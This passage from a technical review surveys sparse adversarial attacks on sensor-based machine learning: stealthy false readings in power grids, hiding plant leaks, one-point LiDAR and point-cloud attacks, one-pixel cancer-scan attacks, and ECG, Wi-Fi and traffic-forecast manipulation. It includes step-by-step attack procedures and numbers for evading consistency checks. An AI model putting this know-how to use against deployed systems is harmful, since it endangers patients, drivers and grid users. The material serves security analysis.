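where $\|\cdot\|_0$ is the L0 count. It is two for the triangle and one after a meter fails. A higher number means that an attacker has to compromise more meters. Liu and colleagues note that other researchers went on to develop security indices, which measure the least effort an attacker needs to reach a particular goal undetected. For one meter, for example, an index can count the fewest meters that must change if that meter's reading is to change without detection.

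The minimum applies when the attacker can choose the best meters. For an attacker who can't, Liu and colleagues proved that any set of more than $m - n$ meters is enough. The hidden changes have $n$ degrees of freedom, one for each entry in $c$. Each meter the attacker can't touch must have a change of zero, which removes at most one degree of freedom. An attacker who controls more than $m - n$ meters leaves fewer than $n$ untouched, so at least one degree of freedom remains.

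In the triangle, $m - n$ is one, so any two meters are enough. A standard test grid with 300 buses has 1,122 meters and 299 unknown angles, so the guarantee applies only to attackers with at least 824 meters. But in simulations, randomly chosen sets of just 30% of the meters allowed a hidden attack about 60% of the time. When the attacker could choose the meters, a simple search took 110 milliseconds to find an attack that used at most four.

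An attacker needs to change only a few meters because each meter depends on only a small part of the grid. Shifting the angle at one bus affects the flows on its own lines and the power entering the grid at that bus and its neighbours. If there is a flow meter at each end of every line, a shift at a bus with one line affects four meters, two for the flow and two for the power entering at either end. A shift at a bus with three lines affects ten. This agrees with the simulations, in which ten meters were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable. A large grid can therefore be as easy to attack as a small one if it has a bus with few connections.

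Finding the fewest meters an attack needs is difficult on a large grid. For attacks that aim for a chosen error, Liu and colleagues show that the search is NP-complete, so they used an approximate method. This method may miss attacks that need fewer meters, so their counts are upper limits on the minimum.

The attacker also has to know $H$, which changes whenever equipment goes out of service. Real power flows aren't exactly linear, so false readings based on the linear approximation may have less effect on a large grid. The 2009 version warns that the consequences could be catastrophic, but the 2011 version adds that experienced operators may notice something wrong.

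### What the check adds to a learned model

Changing one meter in the triangle by 3 moved the estimate of $x_1$ by 2, so the estimate is easy to disturb. The residual check protects against this because the attacker must also change a second meter to match the first.

A fault classifier that doesn't check whether its readings are physically consistent will label any set of them, including combinations that the plant could never produce. Changing one variable can be enough to change the label because the other 51 don't have to agree with it. If software first tested the readings against known physical relations, an attacker would have to both satisfy those relations and fool the classifier. This would help most with sensors that have several independent relations to others, and wouldn't protect a sensor whose reading nothing else can confirm.

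### Concealing a real fault

An attacker may also want to hide something that is really happening, such as a leak. This is called a concealment attack. Many plant anomaly detectors work like the autoencoder described earlier and raise an alarm when they rebuild the readings badly. If $R$ is the detector's reconstruction and $x$ now stands for the plant's readings, an attacker who controls a set $S$ of sensors looks for

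$$\min_a \|(x + a) - R(x + a)\| \qquad \text{with } a_i = 0 \text{ for every sensor } i \text{ outside } S.$$

An attacker can sometimes hide a real fault by changing fewer sensors than it would take to invent a false state. Suppose a tank has sensors for inflow, the rise in its contents and outflow, all in litres per minute. The rise should equal the inflow minus the outflow, which is the same relation as in the triangle. Normal readings are 5, 3 and 2. A leak of 3 litres per minute stops the contents rising, so the readings become 5, 0 and 2, with a residual of 1.73. The attacker can bring the residual back to zero by changing only the rise reading, from 0 to 3. The attack in the triangle had to change two sensors because the readings agreed beforehand, whereas here the leak has already broken the relation and changing one reading can restore it.

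With a second, independent sensor for the rise, the effect of an attack depends on which sensor the attacker controls. During the leak, both rise sensors report 0 and the residual is 1.90. An attacker who controls only one of them can lower the residual to 1.73 at best, because a larger false rise would contradict the other rise sensor. An attacker who controls the inflow meter can still remove the residual by reporting 2 instead of 5.

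The plant experiments by Zhuo and Pozdnyakov and their colleagues count any wrong label as an error, so their overall rates don't show how often an attacker could make a fault look like normal operation.

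## A few laser points or pixels in LiDAR, cameras and scanners

LiDAR, the laser scanner on many self-driving vehicles, is easier to reach than a factory device because an attacker can shine light into it from the roadside. In a factory, an intruder has to get into the device or the network that carries its readings.

LiDAR fires short infrared pulses in many directions and times their echoes. If an echo returns after time $t$, the object is at a distance of

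$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An echo after 100 nanoseconds therefore means an object 15 metres away. Each echo becomes a point with three coordinates, and the points together form a point cloud. A pulse from an attacker's laser can take the place of a real echo. If it arrives one nanosecond later, the false point moves 15 centimetres further away, but it stays on the line along which the LiDAR was measuring.

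### How a maximum gives one point so much influence

The points in a cloud have no fixed order, so a network has to give the same output whatever order a file lists them in. PointNet, an early and widely used design, computes the same set of features for each point separately and keeps only the largest value of each feature across the points. The points that supply these maxima are called the critical points. The table shows a made-up cloud with four points and three features.

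| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Maximum | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Points A, B and D are critical. Deleting C would not change the output. Suppose the margin is the first maximum plus the second minus the third, which gives 0.8 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.0. Deleting A lowers the second maximum to 0.4 and the margin to 0.5. But an attacker can still use C by moving it. If the move raises C's third feature to 2.0, C becomes critical and the margin falls to −0.3.

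If the network took averages instead, the same move would lower the margin only from 0.575 to 0.10. In a cloud of 1,024 points, the usual size in tests, the move would change the third average by 0.002.

### Moving points in a file

Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, looked for the fewest points that an attacker has to move. Their attack gives each point $i$ a shift $e_i$ and a selection value $a_i$ between 0 and 1, and moves the point by $a_i e_i$. It then minimizes

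$$0.15\sum_i a_i + 50\,D(P,P') + \max(0,\,m(P')),$$

where $D$ measures how far the altered cloud $P'$ is from the original $P$, and $m$ is the margin. The first term pushes most selection values to exactly zero, which leaves those points where they were. The last term vanishes once the network errs.

The attack fooled PointNet on 89.4% of computer-designed shapes by moving an average of 36 of their 1,024 points. On real indoor scans, it succeeded on 91.7% with 34 points. Although the attack started from a random selection, about half of the points it chose were critical, and 80% were critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point. Adding about 38 new points worked as well as moving existing ones.

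*Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (Tan and Kotthaus, 2021) reduced the number of changed points to one. The attack chooses the point with integrated gradients, a method that estimates each input's contribution by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. It then moves the point in small steps that lower the predicted class's score, adding random noise when progress stalls. Without the noise, the attack succeeded only 56.1% of the time. Choosing the point by its ordinary gradient lowered the success rate from 98.7% to 82.5%.

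The table compares the two attacks on computer-designed shapes. Each distance is how far the altered cloud departs from the original at the point where they differ most. The distances are only roughly comparable because Kim and colleagues scaled each shape to fit a cube one unit wide, while Tan and Kotthaus used a range of −1 to 1 on each axis.

| Network | Kim: success | Kim: points moved | Kim: distance | One point: success | One point: distance |
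|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.4% | 36 | 0.02 | 98.7% | 0.85 |
| PointNet++ | 88.8% | 59 | 0.04 | 99.1% | 16.1 |
| DGCNN | 62.2% | 107 | 0.04 | 90.9% | 1.69 |

The 99.1% for PointNet++ is much less impressive than it looks, because the attack had to move the point about eight times the width of the whole range. For an object the size of a car, that would put the point some 30 metres away. PointNet++ and DGCNN combine information from neighbouring points, which makes a modest shift in one of them less effective. The one-point attack also gave little control over which wrong class the model chose. On PointNet, it reached the second most likely class 58.5% of the time and a randomly chosen class 20.9% of the time.

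Tan and Kotthaus ran the same attack on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. It succeeded on 1.2% of images when the changed pixel had to stay within the valid brightness range, and on 51.7% when it could take any value. Much of PointNet's weakness therefore comes from the unlimited range of a coordinate. Much of the rest comes from using the maximum to combine the points, as the researchers showed by testing other ways of combining them.

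| PointNet combines features by | Normal accuracy | One-point success |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 87.1% | 98.7% |
| Average | 83.8% | 44.8% |
| Sum | 76.7% | 16.7% |
| Median | 74.5% | 0.9% |

The median nearly stopped the attack because one extreme value hardly affects it, but it lowered accuracy by 12.6 points. When every cloud has 1,024 points, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, so the gap between their results must come from how the networks trained or how well the attack's settings suited them. These factors may also explain part of the other differences.

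A simple filter for stray points flagged 98.6% of the point clouds altered by Tan and Kotthaus's attack, and they concluded that the attack poses no serious threat to existing networks. The attack by Kim and colleagues is harder to filter because its points stay close to the surface. But both attacks edit a file and can move a point in any direction, which a laser can't do.

### False obstacles from a few dozen laser returns

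In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) worked out what an attacker could do with points that a laser can physically create. In the laboratory, they reliably injected about 60 points into a Velodyne VLP-16, a 16-laser LiDAR, across 8 degrees of its horizontal view. By comparison, a real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points across 15 degrees.

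Cao and colleagues tested laser points that weren't tailored to the network by adding them to road data from Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They replayed recorded attacks, moved them to 100 angles and tried 100 random shapes of 160 points, but none made Apollo detect an obstacle.

They then used the network's internals to decide where to put the points. The attack moved a recorded group of points nearer or further, rotated it around the car and stretched its height, so it had only three numbers to adjust instead of a position for every point. Gradient steps alone often got stuck, and succeeded 18.9% of the time on average across limits of 20, 40 and 60 points. Starting from many positions raised the average to 43.3%, and the success rate with 60 points to about 75%.

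Apollo's own processing made the attack easier. The software divided the road into a flat grid and summarized the points in each cell, which lost most of the height information. As a result, it could group ordinary ground reflections with the false points. In one case, 20 injected points became part of an obstacle with 283 points.

In a simulator, one false obstacle made the software cut its planned speed from 43 km/h to zero within a second. Another kept the car waiting after a traffic light turned green. The simulator did not model physics and Cao and colleagues did no road tests, so these results cover only the software's decisions. The study also combined road data from a 64-laser LiDAR with injected points from tests on the 16-laser model.

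*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) raised the number of points to 200 and removed the need for access to the network. The attack injects points 5 to 8 metres ahead, in a pattern shaped like part of a vehicle. A detector has to accept some sparse patterns, because a distant or partly hidden real car also returns few points.

### What newer LiDAR units changed

Both studies assumed that an attacker can place each point as planned. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested this assumption on a wider range of LiDAR models. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, enough to draw a complete car. An attacker who can do that doesn't need to exploit a weakness in the network, and the attack is no longer sparse.

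Of the seven models tested, only the VLP-16 let attackers draw a chosen shape. Another older model fires two lasers at once, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance. Newer models vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognizable pattern, known as a fingerprint. Manufacturers added these features mainly to stop LiDAR units from interfering with one another.

Timing variation scatters the false points. If a LiDAR fires 10 nanoseconds earlier or later than the attacker expects, the false point is 1.5 metres out of place. Across the five models with this feature, the typical error ranged from 1.5 metres for the most regular timing to 110 metres for the least regular. Sato and colleagues simulated the effect on PointPillars, a common vehicle detector, after training it on five road datasets.

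| Training data | Success with regular timing | Average success with varied timing |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The test counted any detection that overlapped the intended position, even if it fitted badly. Even so, the same design was either almost immune or completely vulnerable, depending on its training data. The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes data could detect a car from as few as 10 points, which makes them good at finding distant cars but also easy to deceive.

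Fingerprinting lets through only the false pulses that happen to match, which is about 100 points in one model. Using only 100 random points from a false car reduced the attack's success by just 3% on average. This is the clearest evidence that a few laser returns are enough for an attack, although Sato and colleagues left ordinary placement errors out of this test.

Hiding a real object takes far more points. An attacker can flood the sensor with rapid pulses, which scatter the real points to random distances. This attack hid five parked cars from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds. When fingerprinting limited the attack to about 100 points, its success fell by 63% on average, because the remaining points still showed the car.

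### Tests on moving vehicles

Earlier experiments targeted stationary sensors or vehicles moving at 5 km/h or less. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a LiDAR on a car driving at up to 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. They tried to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The table gives the share of scans at 60 km/h in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The Livox varies its timing, while the Hesai uses fingerprinting and needed a modified attack.

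| Distance to pedestrian | Livox, no attack | Livox, attack | Hesai, no attack | Hesai, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The Livox result is serious because a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. The Hesai result is weaker than it looks from the success rates, because at 20 to 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian as often without the attack as with it.

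The researchers estimate that an attacker has to remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely. In a test at 60 km/h, they also injected a false wall into an older LiDAR, with about 1,000 points on average at 20 to 30 metres. Neither attack is limited to a few dozen points.

They then attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. At 5 km/h, the vehicle hit an inflatable car that it had stopped for without the attack. At 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there. Autoware found objects by grouping nearby points, so these attacks falsified the measurements and did not exploit a learned model.

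Researchers still disagree about how practical such attacks are. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) argues that they are hard to sustain against moving vehicles because they need precise aim, exact timing and continuous contact, and it studies malware inside the sensor instead. The road tests show that aiming is possible at 60 km/h, but they took place on a straight, flat private road, and the sensor's height was known in advance.

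Cao and colleagues tested only one LiDAR-based system, but other work has widened the range of targets. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in systems that use LiDAR to locate a vehicle. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made this attack more effective in cities and indoors, where many surrounding features normally help the vehicle correct its position. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) coordinates false signals to a LiDAR and a camera so that both detect the same nonexistent object. *ATLAS* (2026) provides a common test of injection and removal attacks on real driving sequences, and covers detectors that combine several scans or add camera images.

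### Why light can rarely change a single camera pixel

The one-pixel attack changes a number in an image file. To produce the same change with light, an attacker would have to get it through several stages of a camera:

1. The lens spreads even a tiny spot of light over several neighbouring pixels.
2. Each pixel on a typical sensor measures only red, green or blue. The camera estimates the other two colours from neighbouring pixels, a step known as demosaicing. In the simplest method, raising one red measurement by 200 also raises the red value of the four adjacent pixels by 100 and of the four diagonal ones by 50. One altered measurement has now changed nine pixels.
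3. JPEG compression converts each block of 8 × 8 pixels into 64 frequency values and rounds them. A change of 100 in one pixel's brightness changes each of these values by at most 25. If the rounding step is 60, a frequency value that was zero stays zero. The fine detail disappears, and the remaining change spreads across the block.
4. Software usually shrinks the image before a network receives it. If it averages each 3 × 3 block into one pixel, a change of 200 in one pixel becomes a change of 22.

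An attacker could compensate for the shrinking by lighting up the whole 3 × 3 block. But the spot would still have to fall in the right place in every frame while the camera or the scene moves, and Vargas and Su found that a shift of one pixel usually makes the attack fail.

Attacks on real cameras therefore change larger areas. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes GhostStripe, which uses flickering LEDs to put stripes across an image. Many cameras read their sensor one row at a time, so a rapidly flickering light brightens only some rows. If a camera reads a row every 10 microseconds, a one-millisecond flash marks about 100 rows, or 192,000 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide. Infrared lasers can also project patterns that cameras record but people can't see, and *Cross-Modal Phantom* notes that these can make a detector find objects that don't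 exist. Neither method changes only one pixel, although a stripe is sparse if changes are counted by row.

### One pixel in a cancer scan

An attacker who can edit a stored image doesn't face these obstacles. Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) tested this on microscope slides of breast tumours in *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*. They attacked an IBM network that checks 64 × 64 pixel patches for mitosis, or cell division, a sign of how fast a tumour is growing. The network scores each patch from 0 (normal) to 1 (mitosis).

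The attack used differential evolution, like the original one-pixel attack, and needed only the network's scores. Hiding mitosis in a patch took about 9,000 queries on average. Korpihalkola and colleagues attacked only patches that the network had classified correctly and confidently, and counted an attack as successful when the score crossed 0.5.

| Goal | Patches attacked | Searches that got past the first round | Reported successes | Reported rate | Share of all patches |
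|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide mitosis | 5,343 | 3,749 | 3,407 | 91% | 64% |
| Create false mitosis | 80,725 | 205 | 173 | 84% | 0.2% |

The reported rates leave out searches that stopped after the first round, though the researchers regard them as failures. Including them lowers the success rate for hiding mitosis to 64%, which is still high for changing one pixel in 4,096. In 17% of all patches, the attack pushed the score below 0.05, so the network was confidently wrong.

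Attacks meant to create false mitosis almost never worked, and the reported count of 173 successes can't be right. The median score after these 205 attacks was 0.31, so at most 102 can have ended above 0.5. Korpihalkola and colleagues suggest that the network responds to large dark blobs, which one pixel can't imitate, though a bright pixel inside an existing blob can apparently disrupt it. This is the reverse of LiDAR, where a few points can create a false car but can't hide a real one.

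The study attacked individual patches rather than complete diagnoses. A slide contains many patches, and an attacker who wanted to make a fast-growing tumour look slow-growing would probably have to hide mitosis in a lot of them. Most of the altered pixels were pure yellow, so they would be easy to notice on close inspection. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* lists a follow-up from 2021 that optimizes the colour. An attacker could also avoid human inspection by altering the file just before the software analyses it. The patches in this test were in PNG format, which preserves every pixel exactly. If a hospital's system applied JPEG compression after the alteration, the compression could weaken a single-pixel change, as a camera does.

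## What makes an attack practical and which deployed systems are exposed

An attacker who can edit a stored cancer scan may only have to change one pixel. Most attackers have less direct access to the model's input. Their change has to pass through a sensor, a data link and the software that cleans the readings, and it may also have to get past a person who checks the result.

### From the attacker to the model

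Suppose an attacker wants to stop the cold store's model from noticing a failing compressor. Someone inside the store could hold ice against the thermometer and falsify one sensor's readings for a few minutes. Someone nearby might forge the thermometer's wireless messages. Someone with a password could edit the database and rewrite every reading from every sensor. Needing to change only a few values therefore makes the necessary access easier to get only when the attacker has to gain control of each reading or device separately. Anyone who can edit the whole database gains little from changing only five values, unless larger changes would attract attention.

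Research papers often assume that the attacker has access to the system. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey of 127 papers, rated how realistic their assumptions about the attacker were and found an average of 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 3. Most of the papers assumed white-box access. The survey also mentions an attack on radar gesture recognition that alters only the padding, the filler that brings recordings to the same length. Software normally adds padding after the radar has finished measuring, so a person standing in front of the radar could not carry out this attack.

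Access also determines which values the attacker can change. If an attack works through only four of a plant's 52 variables, an intruder who controls one randomly chosen sensor has a 1 in 13 chance of controlling one of those four.

Limiting an attack to a few data points doesn't reduce how much the attacker needs to know about the model, and it can make the search for a successful change longer. The original one-pixel attack may need 40,400 queries for one attempt. A monitor that accepts one reading a minute would take four weeks to answer that many, and the trials would appear in its records. The attacker would have to prepare the attack on a copy of the model or a substitute.

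An attack on a single reading has only one change to time, but it fails completely if it misses that reading. If an attack changes all 96 readings in a window and one change arrives too late, the other 95 still take effect. A live attacker also has to act before the model receives the reading.

Ordinary data processing can shrink an isolated change. Suppose the thermometer sends a reading every minute and the model receives hourly averages. Raising one reading from 4.0 to 40.0 degrees, the top of the thermometer's range, raises the hourly average by only 0.6 degrees. Raising all 60 readings by 0.6 degrees has the same effect on the average and looks much less strange.

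The single report of 40.0 degrees would also fail any sensible check on how fast a temperature can change. Comparing sensors with one another, as power grids do, can also catch sparse changes. Both kinds of check are harder to pass when an attacker can change only a few data points.

The resulting error also has to be worth the effort. If a monitor raises an alarm only after three abnormal windows in a row, one false "abnormal" label won't trigger it by itself. The attacker may also have simpler options. Someone who can reach the thermometer could perhaps unplug the compressor, and someone who can edit the database might be able to delete the alarm. Attacking through the model makes sense mainly when people would notice open sabotage.

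### Adversarial beats in a live heart trace

*Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* tested several of these conditions on a person's live ECG. The attack targeted a network that sorts heartbeats into five classes, including normal, premature atrial and premature ventricular beats.

The researchers used the network's internals to compute "adversarial beats", short waveforms that change how the network classifies a heartbeat when added to the signal. An attacker can't predict the next heartbeat or aim precisely within it, so each waveform had to work on any class of beat and at varying positions. Its frequencies had to stay between 0.5 and 50 Hz, because the monitoring software filters out the rest. Its peaks also had to stay low, or the software that separates the beats would count extra ones.

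This filter would weaken an attack on a single reading. ECG devices usually take 300 to 360 readings a second. At 300 a second, the signal can contain frequencies up to 150 Hz, and the filter keeps about a third of that range. An ideal filter would turn a spike of 1.0 in one reading into a bump that peaks at 0.33 and falls to 0.28 in the readings on either side and 0.14 in the next ones out.

The hardware attack worked as follows:

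1. Read the person's ECG for five seconds and find the heartbeats.
2. Scale the prepared waveform to match their height and spacing.
3. Generate a five-second signal that repeats the waveform in the same rhythm.
4. Add this signal to the real ECG before the target device converts it to numbers.

The participant had no heart disorder, so the classifier should have labelled every beat normal. The researchers ran ten two-minute trials without an attack and ten with each of two attack waveforms, injecting the waveform 40 times per trial. The table compares the hardware results with a digital test of the same waveforms.

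| Target class | Success in the digital test | Extra beats in the target class, per 40 injections |
|---|---|---|
| Premature atrial | 65.4% | about 5 |
| Premature ventricular | 56.2% | about 3 |

Success therefore fell to roughly 12% and 8% on real hardware. Even without an attack, the classifier labelled an average of 11.6 beats per trial as premature atrial, more than twice as many as the attack added. The ventricular waveform caused more disruption than its success rate suggests, because the classifier put about 45 beats per trial in a class that was neither normal nor ventricular, compared with about 12 without an attack.

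The researchers suspect that hardware noise and poor scaling weakened the attack. Their device used the average beat spacing over five seconds, which may not have fitted each beat closely.

This attack changed more than a few points. The participant's heart beat about 150 times in two minutes, so at 300 readings a second each beat would contain about 240 readings. A waveform that covered only a quarter of a beat would alter 60 of them.

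### Altered packets that mislead Wi-Fi sensing

Wi-Fi sensing recognizes what people are doing from the way their bodies disturb radio signals. A common type of Wi-Fi channel has 52 narrow bands called subcarriers, and every packet includes pilot symbols that the receiver knows in advance. For subcarrier $k$, the receiver divides the signal it receives by the expected signal $x_k$ to find the channel's effect $h_k$. If the transmitter secretly multiplies the pilot symbol by $\alpha_k$, the receiver instead calculates

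$$\frac{\alpha_k h_k x_k}{x_k} = \alpha_k h_k,$$

apart from noise. The calculation can't separate a change made by the transmitter from one caused by a person in the room.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) changed pilot symbols in WiFi packets to control what a sensing network detects (*Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*). In one test, multiplying a pilot symbol by 3 raised the measured strength of its subcarrier from 1.19 to 3.59. The experiments used two programmable radios instead of a commercial router. A real attacker would have to install altered firmware on a router, perhaps by using a default password or disguising the firmware as an update.

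The researchers worked with 35 volunteers, who performed six activities in an apartment, in an office and on a balcony. In 90.47% of cases, the attack made the network that recognizes activities output the one the attacker had chosen. In 83.83% of cases, it made the network that identifies people output the person the attacker had chosen. Packet loss rose only from 14.2% to 16.2%, so users would be unlikely to notice a slower connection.

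Those rates are for an attacker who has the target network. The next table shows the results when Li and colleagues prepared the attack on one convolutional network for activity recognition and used it against other networks.

| Target network | Success in reaching the chosen activity |
|---|---|
| Same design, trained on different people | 66.0% |
| Different convolutional design | 49.1% |
| LSTM | 27.2% |
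| Transformer | 20.0% |

They put the success rate of random guessing at 18%, so the attack barely worked on the transformer. But when they prepared the attack on a transformer directly, it succeeded 86.8% of the time, so the attacker's lack of knowledge had protected the transformer much more than its design had.

This attack, too, could change more than a few data points. It could scale all 52 subcarriers in every packet by factors between 0.5 and 3, and the transmitter sent 50 packets a second. The attacker had to choose only 52 numbers and control one device, but could change nearly everything the network received.

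An attacker without access to the router can use a separate device to interfere with the signal. *IS-WARS*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, used a transmitter for ZigBee, a low-power wireless standard common in smart homes. Its signal overlaps some of the Wi-Fi subcarriers, and the receiver measures the added power as part of the channel. With the ZigBee device between a Wi-Fi transmitter and receiver one metre apart, a weak signal raised the measured strength by about 10% on average. A stronger signal made the Wi-Fi transmitter pause or the receiver discard packets, so the attacker has to keep the power within a limited range.

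This comes closer to a sparse attack because a ZigBee channel is only about a tenth as wide as a Wi-Fi channel. But Huang and colleagues note that existing detectors can find interference concentrated in a narrow frequency range and are less useful against interference spread over many subcarriers. So an attacker again has a reason to change more values.

### Real traffic that shifts a capacity forecast

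Mobile operators can use a learned forecaster to decide how much capacity to reserve for each cell, the area that one antenna serves. The forecaster learns to predict slightly more than the expected demand, because reserving too little capacity can breach the operator's service agreements, while reserving too much wastes money.

Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, describe an attacker who changes the traffic itself. In each time interval, the attacker does the following:

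1. Estimate how much traffic the cell will carry in the next interval.
2. Query the forecaster with three versions of the current reading: unchanged, higher by a fixed amount and lower by the same amount.
3. Choose the version whose forecast would cost the operator most.
4. Before the interval ends, add traffic from the attacker's own devices or disconnect devices that were already transmitting.

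An attacker can estimate a cell's load by listening to unencrypted control signals with commercially available radio equipment. Querying the operator's forecaster is harder, and an attacker without access to it would have to train a substitute.

The researchers simulated the attack on two sets of recorded traffic, one from Milan and one released by the International Telecommunication Union. They also simulated the attacker's estimates by adding noise to the true future values. When each change could be up to 10% of peak traffic, the share of forecasts below actual demand rose from 2.9% to 10.5% in Milan and from 2.3% to 4.4% in the other dataset.

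The attack moved the forecasts by similar amounts in both places, 21% and 17% on average. Milan had more shortages because more of its forecasts were just above demand. The gap between forecast and demand is much like a classifier's margin, because the smaller it is, the smaller the change needed to cause a shortage.

The attacker's traffic is real, so the meter records it correctly and no check for faulty readings would reject it. However, the attack could require a lot of traffic. If a cell carries 100 gigabytes in its busiest ten minutes, a 10% change requires 10 gigabytes, or about 133 megabits per second. To lower the reading by that much, the attacker must already be sending that traffic.

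Each decision alters one reading, so this is the closest of the three main demonstrations to a few-point attack. But the attacker makes a new decision in every interval, and the forecaster's window contains only six readings. In Milan, where each interval lasted ten minutes, an attacker who acted every time would have altered the whole window within an hour. After the attack stopped, its effect was strongest on the next forecast, noticeable on the one after, and then faded.

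### How exposed deployed systems are

The survey gives success rates of 85% to 98% for digital attacks and 70% to 97% for hardware tests, but the hardware figures cover only Wi-Fi and radar. The ECG experiment shows that the drop in success from digital attacks to hardware tests can be much larger. The table compares the main kinds of system.

| System | Who could alter the input | Strongest evidence | Main obstacle |
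|---|---|---|---|
| ECG monitors | Hospital staff, patients, manufacturers | Bench test on one person | Filtering and visible distortion |
| Motion-sensing wearables | Someone who has hacked one device | Recorded data | No hardware demonstration |
| Industrial fault monitors | An insider or an intruder in the plant's network | Simulated plant and recorded data | Reaching a useful sensor |
| Electricity load forecasts | Someone who controls meters, inverters or outside data feeds | Recorded data | Averaging over many customers |
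| Hosted forecasting services | Anyone who can alter the customer's data | Recorded data sent to commercial models | Reaching that data |
| Vehicle perception | Someone at the roadside | Tests on moving vehicles | Protections in newer LiDAR |

The ECG researchers tested the kind of system they expect hospitals to adopt, not a commercial product. They suggest that a patient might hide an irregular heartbeat to avoid medical costs, or that hospital staff might invent one to charge for unnecessary procedures. They consider staff the most likely attackers because staff can reach the device and may know details of the classifier. A specialist who looked at the trace could notice the added waveforms. It would also be easier for a dishonest patient to let a healthier person wear the monitor.

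The survey found no physically validated attacks on wearables that track movement. Changes computed for one sensor fooled a model that used a different sensor between 0% and 80% of the time, depending on the type of sensor and its place on the body. An attack prepared on a wrist device might therefore fail completely against one on the ankle.

Some of the clearest digital evidence for attacks on a single sensor comes from industrial monitoring, but in the tests by Zhuo and colleagues the attacker could choose which variable to change. A test in a working plant would have to include the alarms on individual sensors and the operators who watch them. An intruder who has already reached the control network may also be able to change equipment settings directly.

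*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* lists smart meters, industrial control systems and outside data suppliers as sources that an electricity forecaster may not fully control. But one household meter has little influence on a regional forecast. If a million homes use an average of one kilowatt each, a meter that falsely adds ten kilowatts changes the total by 0.001%. An attacker would do far more damage by altering the regional total after the software has added up the meters. A forecast for a single building or solar farm is more exposed, because one meter may supply its whole history.

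Hosted services make the model easier to query. Nixtla's TimeGPT charges for each query and offers limited free trials, so an attacker can buy access to the same basic model as the victim. An attacker willing to pay could make the 900 or so queries that nVITA needs for one window. If a utility runs an open model without training it further, an attacker can download the same weights. In both cases, the attacker still needs a way to alter the victim's data before it reaches the model.

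The road tests on vehicles with LiDAR, including one running Autoware, are the most realistic in this group, but the evidence that changing a few laser returns is enough comes from simulation. Radar can also be attacked physically. The survey cites inexpensive reflective tags that falsified a radar's measurements of distance, angle and speed with 91% to 97% accuracy, although this attack does not target a few chosen values.

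Changing only a few data points is therefore most effective against a system that relies on one short series from one source, with little filtering and no second sensor. A forecast for a single site is closer to this than a hospital ECG monitor or a car with several kinds of sensor. Attacks on such forecasts have so far been shown only in digital experiments, so this judgement is based on how the forecasts receive their data.

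### Evidence from outside research

All the attacks described here were experiments, most of them on recorded data or on equipment the researchers controlled. There is some field evidence that attackers could gain access. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* refers to software and configuration flaws in deployed inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. These flaws allowed false measurements, but they don't show that anyone has used a few false readings to mislead a learned model.

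Public reports would also be a poor guide to how often these attacks happen. A single false reading looks much like a sensor fault, and investigators may be unable to tell the two apart later if the company didn't keep the exact inputs its model received. A wrong forecast is even harder to trace to an attack, because forecasts are often wrong anyway.

### What the rules ask of makers

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their makers must address threats that include inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't specify how many altered pixels or readings a system must withstand.

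These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, set new starting dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the change was that the technical standards were late. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ECG classifier sold in 2027 could therefore stay in private use for years without having to meet Article 15.

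The 2026 regulation also narrows what counts as a safety component. The system must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so software meant only to improve performance or efficiency doesn't qualify. A model that forecasts electricity demand for trading, or mobile traffic for capacity planning, would probably fall outside the definition even if an attack on it could cause large financial losses.

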